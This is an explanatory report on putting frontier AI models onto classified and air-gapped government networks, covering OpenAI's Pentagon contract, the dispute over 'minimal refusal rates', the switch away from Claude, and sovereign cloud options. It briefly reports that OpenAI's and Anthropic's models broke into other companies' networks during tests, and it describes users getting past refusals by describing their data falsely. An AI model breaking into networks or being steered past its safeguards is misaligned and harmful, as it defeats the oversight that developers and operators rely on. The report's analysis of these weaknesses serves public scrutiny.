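OpenAI says it would respond to a violation by terminating the contract, though it does not expect to need to. The model could keep running after that until whoever operates the servers switched it off. OpenAI did not name the cloud provider in its account of the agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, though the two companies had just announced a partnership for business customers.

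After the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September, OpenAI would also have to consider how the department might respond. The department agreed to OpenAI's terms, which should count in the company's favour. But the court's reasoning would seem to apply more strongly to a developer that could block military uses than to Anthropic, which could not.

The government blacked out all of the contract's "System Oversight" section before releasing the document. The section might give OpenAI the access the company described or set out how the department oversees OpenAI's staff. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the comparison does not yet show that OpenAI obtained more than they did.

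Some of the arrangements did not exist when OpenAI first described them. On 4 March, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", and the parties had three months to settle the technical details. OpenAI's claim of independent verification therefore partly described a plan. Neither OpenAI nor the department has since published enough to show how much of that plan they carried out.

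### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

Amodei attacked the agreement in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which leaked in early March. He wrote that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. His technical argument was that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the data it receives concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether somebody obtained that data with consent. A user can often get past a refusal by describing the data falsely.

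The same problem affects a classifier that reads the conversation. Suppose a user asks a model to rank 200 vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying weapons. The text could be identical whether an officer will check the list or a program will pass it straight to armed drones. To distinguish the two cases, OpenAI would need records from the targeting system showing who approved each strike. Its account of the agreement does not mention access to records like these.

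Amodei also wrote that Palantir, Anthropic's partner, had offered both companies a classifier that was supposed to block certain uses. He thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees. OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence projects, according to a person familiar with its plans, so his criticism of that product does not necessarily apply to OpenAI's own.

Much of the memo was personal. Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March that the memo had angered several people who had been broadly sympathetic to Anthropic, and that Amodei had apologised. He also had an obvious interest in showing that a rival's deal was worse than the one he had turned down.

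Before the memo leaked, OpenAI had argued in its defence that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safety guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, and that several layers of protection were better than one. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangements for Claude Gov.

But it does not address Amodei's point about context. Live classifiers would probably catch a careless user who openly asked for files on American protesters, which would be a real improvement on a contract alone. They would do much less to stop an office that had decided a programme was legal and described it in neutral terms. In those cases OpenAI also depends on the contract and on the department's reading of the law.

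### The document asking for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* published a passage from the contract papers that raised doubts about the model itself. The passage, from a version of the contract labelled P00003, called for OpenAI to deliver tests and refinements of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version the same day.

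OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language and that the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department. He said OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the department had removed it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

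The 27 February amendment, which covers the classified network, has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The papers therefore show that the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but not whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong, because a model that refuses very little can still have classifiers running alongside it. A military analyst who asks about explosives usually has a good reason, and Anthropic had also adapted Claude after the refusals at the CDC.

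Refusals matter more on a closed network than elsewhere because the rest of the safety stack relies on access that OpenAI may not have. If OpenAI trained away most refusals, its ability to protect the red lines would depend almost entirely on the unpublished parts of the agreement.

### Why OpenAI had not gone in earlier

OpenAI said it "did not jump into a contract for classified deployment" sooner because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready. It also said it had been, and still was, unwilling to remove important technical safeguards to make its models perform better on national security work.

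The company gave this explanation after signing the deal, while defending itself against criticism, so it may be incomplete. It is also hard to reconcile with earlier deployments. Microsoft put GPT-4 on a top secret cloud in 2024, and OpenAI itself delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in 2025. OpenAI was evidently willing to have its models on isolated networks when another organisation ran them. The explanation makes more sense if it refers to a deployment across the military under OpenAI's own name, with many more users and a much wider range of uses.

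If the explanation is true, OpenAI's models stayed off the classified network for a time because the company worried about what the military might do with them. Secrecy rules already required the network to be closed, regardless of that worry. The same worry would have been a reason to keep the models connected to the internet, because OpenAI can monitor them most easily that way.

### What was running by late 2026

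The clearest result so far is ChatGPT Mil, which runs on a connected network. It went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, alongside a version of xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both were cleared for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, for work such as planning, logistics and administration.

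Even the version for controlled unclassified information took longer than expected. Work began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A classified version would need more approvals and a separate copy of everything around the model.

Progress on the classified side is harder to establish. In May the Department of War named OpenAI among eight companies that had agreed to deploy AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the companies' products were now approved for those networks, but neither account gave a date when military staff could start using OpenAI's models there. The Intercept wrote in September that tools based on the four AI companies' prototypes were "now deployed" across classified networks, without saying which ones.

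Some officials may be using OpenAI's models on classified networks through Microsoft instead. OpenAI's promises about its own safety stack would not necessarily cover that use.

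## The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. Security rules already required those networks to be closed. The Pentagon had developed its buying rules over the previous year, through a set of prototype contracts and then an AI strategy. These buying rules determined which models went onto the networks, how quickly, and how much say the developers kept.

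### The prototype contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government can spend under it, not a guaranteed amount. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question.

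Before the prototypes were ready, the CDAO was giving the combatant commands general-purpose models through an Army service that ran on Ask Sage software. Models were also available in the department's data platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, through which military staff used Claude on classified networks.

According to papers The Intercept obtained, the contracts also allowed the department to give the developers test datasets based on military tasks and brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. In return, the companies would brief the department on how their models performed and what was coming next, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises.

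This exchange could partly make up for what a developer loses on a closed network. Even if a company cannot read any prompts, a good set of test questions could show it where its model fails at military work. But the department chooses what to share, and questions written in advance cannot show what users ask. The papers show only that the companies had approval to receive such material, not how much they got.

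The original contracts covered prototypes. Running the resulting systems on classified networks required follow-up deals, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over one of these. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to theirs soon afterwards.

### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent senior leaders the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memo about speed. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," he wrote. He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases.

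That target is hard to meet on a closed network, where staff have to carry in each new version, test it and get it approved. Microsoft came close with GPT-5.2, which it added to its classified clouds the month after OpenAI released it publicly.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate included authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board presumably could not connect a secret network to the internet, because the rules on access to classified information come from the president and Congress, but it could waive many of the department's own testing steps. A model could therefore reach a closed network faster and with less scrutiny, while the network stayed just as isolated.

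Hegseth also wrote in the memo that moving too slowly was a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behaviour does not fully match what people intend. He accepted the risk that models might misbehave in exchange for speed, and he did not suggest keeping the less trustworthy ones more isolated.

Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", because he did not want models with what he called ideological tuning.

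The 30-day target makes the department more dependent on its suppliers, because a developer's refusal to deliver the next version matters more to a customer who wants a new model every month or two. This dependence is in tension with the clause on lawful use. Buying from several developers reduces it. Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on systems that have replaceable parts and that other companies could connect to without the main contractor's help.

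### What the companies signed in May

The announcement of 1 May initially named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Oracle joined a few hours later. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI and its model Grok, develop leading models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle run clouds. NVIDIA designs AI chips and backs Reflection, a startup. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department wanted open-source models as well as proprietary ones, and NVIDIA and Reflection were presumably included to supply the open-source ones.

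In its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War wrote that all eight companies would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on both its secret and its more highly classified networks. This wording does not announce a working service. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' products as approved for those networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were still finalising the details of their contracts. Product approval, a signed contract and a model that people can use are separate stages, and the announcement did not say which stage each company had reached.

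The May announcement may have changed little in practice for several of the eight companies. By then, Microsoft had been selling OpenAI's models on approved secret and top secret clouds for more than a year. AWS had an approved secret cloud and had hosted Claude. OpenAI had amended its contract in February to cover the classified network, and Axios had reported an agreement that month to use Grok in classified systems.

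Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet publicly released an AI model. It is therefore unclear which Reflection model, if any, the department had approved.

The agreements allow "lawful operational use", but Oracle (2026) used the phrase "lawful use" in its announcement. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference matters or whether all eight companies accepted the same terms. The department did not announce when the models would be available or what it was paying. The papers from The Intercept's lawsuit come from the four contracts of 2025, so they include nothing on Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, NVIDIA or Reflection.

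Hegseth's memo called for giving all three million department personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels" through GenAI.mil. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the CDAO, said he wanted more models on GenAI.mil at the secret level and above, for anyone with the department's standard identity card. He expected additional models within a few months. The next two arrived on the unclassified version at the end of August.

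### Why the department wanted several suppliers

Michael's main argument was that the best model keeps changing. In September he told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military would have had good reason to add suppliers even if Anthropic had accepted every term, because it would have been stuck with an inferior tool if its one model had fallen behind competitors.

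The Pentagon's other motive was control. In the post announcing Anthropic's designation, Hegseth wrote that American troops "will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). A supplier has much less power to insist on conditions if it can be replaced in a few weeks. The new agreements may also have been a bargaining tool, since Warren's letter cites a *New York Times* report that defence officials hoped they would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

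Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that having several models helps users too, because they can compare the models' answers, accuracy and speed, and learn that the systems do not all work the same way. She thought the department also needed to train its staff against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to a machine.

Her point about comparison matters more on a closed network, where the developer cannot look for errors, than on the internet. An analyst who puts the same question to two models has at least one way to notice that something is wrong. This check is imperfect because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. Using several models also gives the department more work, since each supplier's model needs its own tests and fails in its own way. A 30-day schedule would mean repeating much of that work whenever a supplier released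 a new version.

Hegseth and Michael wanted closed networks to have what everyone else had. They treated the networks' isolation as a constraint that suppliers would have to work around, and none of the reasons above involves keeping a model off the internet.

### Moving off Claude

Anthropic's removal was the first real test of how easily the department could change models. On 27 February Hegseth gave the department six months to move from Anthropic's services to another provider. Three weeks later Cameron Stanley, who led the CDAO, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

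Part of the difficulty was technical. Staff had to remove Claude from each piece of software separately, and Scientific American noted that any replacement would have to pass strict security reviews before it was used on a classified system. Kahn told the magazine that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

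Government users had also come to rely on Claude. The Intercept cited a March *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. In May, Federal News Network wrote that government officials widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors', and that military users had been slow to give them up.

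On 10 September Michael estimated that the move was about 90% complete, but he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other software had switched "months ago" and the rest was on track to finish by the end of the month. The department had already missed its first deadline, which fell on 27 August, six months after Hegseth's post.

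His forecast does not show whether the last tenth moved on time. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, so the ruling gave the department no reason to stop. But there may have been exceptions. Breaking Defense mentioned reports in May that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

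Michael said the change had "been great". He told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no figures, and he had led the department's side of the dispute. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because users were probably comparing new releases with an installed version that was months old.

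The department could have switched off Claude on the first day, but that would have interrupted work in the middle of a war, so for more than six months the military kept running a model it had declared a security risk. Having several suppliers already installed should make it much easier to switch one off next time.

### What restriction costs on GenAI.mil

The best evidence of what users lose comes from GenAI.mil, which runs on an unclassified, connected network. It shows the effect of military approval and security rules there, but is only indirect evidence of conditions on air-gapped networks.

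The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, which CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) called the first of several frontier models. Vincent reported that officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the launch.

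ChatGPT arrived after "months of security testing", according to Defense One. OpenAI had announced the custom version on 9 February, so it took 203 days to reach users, nearly seven times the 30 days in Hegseth's memo. The testers were dealing with a new product from a supplier new to the platform, so later versions should go through faster. According to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), one official said that Gemini was useful for search and ChatGPT for work with a lot of text. Because of the delay, staff could not choose between them until September.

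The platform is popular by the department's count:

| Date in 2026 | People who had used GenAI.mil |
|---|---|
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million |

*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the July figure, and MeriTalk's report of the Grok launch announcement gives the August one. More than half of the department's three million personnel have therefore tried the platform, although growth seems to have slowed sharply over the summer.

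The number of people who have tried the system doesn't measure how many rely on it. The Department of War reported "tens of millions of prompts" from the first 1.3 million users in five months. Even 90 million would be about 70 prompts each, or roughly one every two days. Many of those people had joined only recently, so regular users were presumably sending far more.

By contrast, an anonymous official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription on a home computer. The official mainly complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other tools. It had no API access, so other software could not send it requests, and the official could not build agents or use the model inside an email inbox.

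This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different systems. The part about agents is also hard to reconcile with the department's report of hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. In July, the GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Perhaps the official lacked access to that feature, or wanted agents that could do more. Another official was so enthusiastic about AI that they refused to look at any work staff had not put through it at least once.

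There is little comparable evidence from classified networks. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations forces, describes CamoGPT, a tool that can process secret information on SIPRNet but cannot search the web. The article repeats a DefenseScoop quote from a defence official who thought CamoGPT and Ask Sage had "more security and applications" than the early GenAI.mil. The official also preferred NIPRGPT, an older unclassified chatbot with about 700,000 users, which the department shut down three weeks after GenAI.mil opened.

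So at least one user thought a tool that worked without the web was better than a new platform on a connected network. That is only an opinion, but it fits the official's complaint about the four hours. A model on an air-gapped network can still be linked to email, files and other software on that network. The official missed those links, which GenAI.mil lacked even though it was not air-gapped. Much of the lost time therefore seems to come from approvals and unfinished engineering, which the department can speed up without connecting anything to the internet.

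The Pentagon has started trying to develop AI agents through Agent Network, one of the seven priority projects in Hegseth's memo. The project is meant to produce agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. On a classified network, such an agent would be cut off from the public internet but connected to many other systems.

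### Secrecy and reliability

Warren's letter was her second to Hegseth on military AI in four months. She complained that the department had released "virtually no details" about the May contracts and asked for their full text by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had received terms that the department had refused Anthropic, and why the department had chosen Reflection.

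She also asked how the department checks AI-generated targeting information and what tests it runs to compare models for a particular use. She noted that the only evidence of success in the May announcement was the number of people using GenAI.mil. This is a fair criticism, because user numbers show that staff find a tool convenient, but a model that makes convincing mistakes could also be very popular. Hegseth's memo requires measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, and ties future funding to them, but the department gave no results on mission impact in May.

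More broadly, Warren objected to the lawful-use standard itself. She argued that it leaves room for serious abuses because no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and the department buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. Supporters of the standard would answer that changing the law is Congress's job and that a software contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

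The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more concerned about who judges the risks. Under the 2025 contracts, developers were to give the department forecasts of the dangers their future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. She said the companies had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and tended to focus on risks that suited them, such as an arms race. She also questioned whether developers were fit to design guardrails, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

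The department wanted the forecasts so it could avoid "strategic surprise". Developers see their new models before anyone else, so it would be foolish to ignore what they know. But on a closed network, few outsiders could check a forecast against what the model later did, so a mistaken or self-serving one might go unnoticed for a long time.

The department has answered its critics only in part. It told The Intercept that two documents in which OpenAI was asked for a model that rarely refuses were drafts released by mistake. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify its redactions in the contracts. When Vincent asked about the new models in August, an official replied that the department was "moving at wartime speed" and repeated that it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier.

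Those replies do not answer Warren's questions about testing and terms. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold which operations a model supports, but a weaker one to withhold the clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, since OpenAI published some of its own in February. The public knows how the department tests models before installing them largely because Anthropic sued and a judge described the process in her ruling.

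The CDAO, which had signed the 2025 contracts and launched GenAI.mil, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

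## Disconnected clouds and locally run models for other governments

Google, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement, sells a version of its cloud that never needs to contact Google. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a set of server racks that customers can install in their own buildings. Since August 2025, the racks have been able to run Gemini, Google's main family of models. Customers include governments outside the United States, which don't have to follow American classification rules, so their reasons for wanting isolation are a good check on how much of the demand for it comes from secrecy.

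Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" for organisations with strict sovereignty and regulatory requirements. Sovereignty here means that the customer's own country controls the data and computers, so that a foreign company or government cannot read the data or cut off the service.

### Installing and repairing a cloud without a connection

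Google first checks the building's space, power and cooling. It then designs the system, and a hardware supplier ships the servers already mounted in racks. Because the software cannot arrive over the network, someone has to download it on a computer with internet access, copy it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and carry it in.

Staff inside then calculate a checksum, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the expected one. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* also tells customers to download the manuals beforehand. A matching checksum shows that the software is intact, but not how a model will behave.

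Google issues updates as numbered releases, with smaller repairs between them. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.1 hotfixes* lists at least 17 such repairs for that version alone. One dealt with stored data that had become unavailable because of mismatched encryption keys. A customer on an isolated network has to bring a repair like this into the network before it can be applied, whereas on the public cloud Google's engineers would normally make it themselves.

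Some of the faults affect monitoring. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), usage dashboards for the AI services could display "No data". The same release fixed a fault that had left one type of storage audit log switched off. Neither problem was in Gemini itself, but these tools matter because Google has promised customers audit logs and access controls that let them monitor all data going in and out of the AI environment. On a closed network, the customer's own logs may be the only record of what a model has done.

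A vendor's staff can still have access to an air-gapped system. In Palmer (2025), *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*, Google described the isolated platform for US defence and intelligence customers as "physically located and managed by Google". Google employees with clearances could presumably see more there than Anthropic can see of Claude Gov. Other customers can run the racks themselves, although Google Cloud says that staff must request a privileged mode through a support ticket to change the underlying system software. Who can monitor Gemini or switch it off therefore depends more on who operates the platform than on the air gap.

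### Which versions of Gemini are available

The US government approved the cloud before Google put Gemini on it. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced in 2024 that the cloud was authorized to host secret and top secret work for the intelligence agencies and top secret work for the Defense Department. The department approved it for secret data, Impact Level 6, in May 2025.

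SiliconANGLE's *Google looks to spearhead AI adoption in the public sector* (2024) reported in October that Google planned to offer Gemini for secret and top secret work in early 2025. Palmer reported that Gemini was available at both levels by 28 May 2025. Other customers got access on 27 August, when Google released Gemini for general use on the air-gapped product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

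TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model customers could run on their own premises. That is true of products on general sale, but OpenAI had delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos three months before Google's August release.

The isolated version has since fallen behind Google's online service. In *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, Lagonsin (2026) reported on 30 October that Gemini 3.5 Flash was now generally available on the air-gapped cloud. Google offers a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, through Gemini Enterprise, its online service for businesses, according to Google Cloud's *AI and Cloud Computing Services*. Flash models are built for speed, and Lagonsin does not mention a new version of Pro.

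Hardware may explain part of the delay. In the same update, Google made Nvidia's newer B300 systems generally available on the air-gapped product, to run Gemini and other models at a larger scale. Public cloud customers can use new chips without buying them, but a customer with its own racks may have to replace equipment.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" as approved for secret data but gives no version numbers, so US customers cannot tell from it which version they are entitled to.

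Google also sells a portable appliance in a rugged case, which troops can carry and keep disconnected for as long as a mission requires. Palmer listed translation, speech recognition and reading text from images among its functions, but not Gemini. To update it, staff download files from Google's online storage and move them to a separate upgrade machine, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*. The appliance is an example of edge deployment, but its AI is much smaller and more specialised than a frontier model.

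### Staying disconnected and being able to disconnect

Google's "connected" version of the product also runs Gemini on the customer's premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) promoted both versions as a way to have advanced AI without compromising on sovereignty, but the two versions give the customer very different amounts of control.

In one connected service, a Google technician installs Gemini on a single approved server with eight Nvidia chips. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which keep its memory encrypted while it works. The server needs an internet connection so that Google can constantly verify that nobody has tampered with this environment. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud.

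This arrangement keeps prompts on the customer's hardware and probably helps Google protect its weights. But Google, or anyone who cut the cable, could stop the model by ending the connection. A government worried only about where its data is might accept that risk, but one that feared losing the service in a dispute with the United States would not.

Google is planning something in between for Europe. In November 2026 it said it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local partners operate. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the local operator could keep the system running for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google, and could block updates in an emergency. Customers or local partners can also hold the main encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Google gave no launch date and warned that deployments in strictly regulated countries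 such as France would still need approval for each project.

LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026) named the French defence and electronics company Thales and its cloud business S3NS among the partners Google is relying on. The people with day-to-day access to the machines would then be local staff, who would be subject to French law.

A secret network has to stay off the internet at all times, because one connection could leak a document, but a customer whose concern is losing its supplier can stay connected in ordinary times, as long as the service would keep running if it were cut off. The 12 months should be enough to find a replacement, although by the end the model would be old and the software would lack a year of security fixes.

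The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might put hidden behaviour into a future version of Claude, and a European government could have the same fear about an American supplier. An operator that can block updates at least has time to test them first.

### What the buyers outside the United States want

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, note that the leading model providers are often foreign companies whose laws and commercial incentives differ from those of the governments that buy from them. For example, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that an American company controls, even if the servers are in another country. Such a demand is much less useful if the company has no access to the data.

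Singapore was among the earliest government customers for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* named three of its agencies: CSIT, which does technical work for the defence ministry; GovTech, which builds digital public services; and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other home security services. CSIT presumably has secrets to protect, but GovTech's work is mostly civilian, so secrecy is less likely to be its main reason for using the product. SiliconANGLE described the product as meant for organisations with strict rules on where they can keep data.

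Private customers have similar reasons, though these don't involve classified information. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI mentioned data locality and regulation when Google launched the product. Samsung SDS, a South Korean technology company, told Google that running Gemini locally let it analyse factory data without the delay of a distant cloud and keep control of its intellectual property.

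Three defence customers in Europe chose Google's air-gapped cloud in 2025: the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), the British Ministry of Defence, and BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems. Google presented the deals in terms of sovereignty, which helps explain why the customers wanted a cloud that did not depend on a link to an American company. But all three handle classified material, so they would have needed closed networks from any supplier. The contracts cover cloud services in general and do not by themselves show how much the customers use Gemini.

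These buyers' reasons can be hard to separate because one set of server racks can satisfy all of them. A defence ministry may want to protect secrets, keep its data under national law and guard against being cut off, then call the whole purchase "sovereign". Suppliers also have a commercial reason to prefer that word, since it appeals to many customers who have no secrets.

### OpenAI's work with NATO

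NCIA also buys AI from OpenAI, apparently without an air gap. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the agency was giving NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models. The institutions can use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes, as part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders.

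OpenAI described the arrangement as access to its models, which usually means an online service. It also reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and 300 billion a month is more than 100,000 a second. OpenAI would know that figure automatically if the models ran on its own service, although NATO could have reported it. A closed installation would need a lot of dedicated hardware to handle that load.

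Earlier that month, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia had used AI agents and Daybreak in Crossed Swords, an exercise that trains people in offensive cyber operations, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators had built and deployed agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. Such exercises usually take place on a practice network separate from real systems, so the agents may have attacked targets on a closed network while the model behind them ran in an ordinary data centre.

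If so, NATO has an air-gapped cloud for sensitive data and uses some of OpenAI's most capable hacking models online. This makes sense if NATO decides what to isolate based on the data and the task, since defenders of live networks need current information and a lot of computing power. If it isolated models based on how dangerous they were, one would expect the hacking models to be the isolated ones.

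### Running open-weight models

A government can also avoid depending on a cloud company by downloading a model whose weights are public. Its staff copy the weights onto a closed network and run the model with their own software. This gives the government at least as much control over the model as Los Alamos has over o3, and the developer does not need to know that the government is using the model.

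When Google first announced Gemini for customers' own data centres, Shirodkar (2025) said that customers who could not use the public cloud had previously been limited to open-source models. Lagonsin reported that the air-gapped product now also supports Google's open model, Gemma, and models from the French company Mistral. A ministry that runs an open Mistral model on Google's racks could later move it to another supplier's hardware, but it would need Google's agreement to move Gemini.

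France has gone further by buying from Mistral, a company under its own jurisdiction. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and several related public bodies use Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. The ministry presented this as a way to keep control of its data and technology. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models but keeps others private, so the ministry gets more than it could download for free. It can also ask Mistral's engineers for help without depending on a foreign company.

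Lu and colleagues describe a related civilian project that France and Germany announced in November 2025 with Mistral and the German software company SAP. The system for public administration would run entirely in European data centres under a board of European nationals. The board requirement concerns who is in charge of the system, which could still be connected to the internet.

The United States also has an interest in open models, even though most of the leading closed ones are American. In November 2024, Meta began allowing US defence agencies and their contractors to use its open Llama models, and Scale AI then adapted one for its military platform, Donovan. Once the department has a copy of an open model, the developer cannot gain leverage by threatening to withdraw access. This matters to the department because it has just spent months replacing Claude.

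A government that uses an open-weight model still has to trust its developer. Lu and colleagues point out that most models described as open-source are only open-weight, and that their developers do not fully disclose the training data or process. The downloaded model could therefore contain a hidden flaw. The government can examine and retrain the weights, which it usually cannot do with a closed model, but doing so takes expertise many governments lack.

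### The price of independence

Lu and colleagues describe a range of options between buying and building. Sending requests to a company's online service is the quickest option and needs almost no hardware, but the data has to leave the government's network. A private copy of a commercial model keeps the data inside a controlled environment and prevents the model from changing unexpectedly. It can be cheaper than paying per request if people use it heavily, and more expensive if they do not.

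Unlike chips in a public cloud, chips on an isolated network cannot serve another customer when one is idle. A small ministry might therefore pay for a lot of computing power that it needs only on its busiest days.

Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control, including over the model's values and knowledge, but can be prohibitively expensive. Adapting an open model costs far less and still gives the government full control of the finished weights. In either case, the government has to provide good data, suitable hardware and skilled staff.

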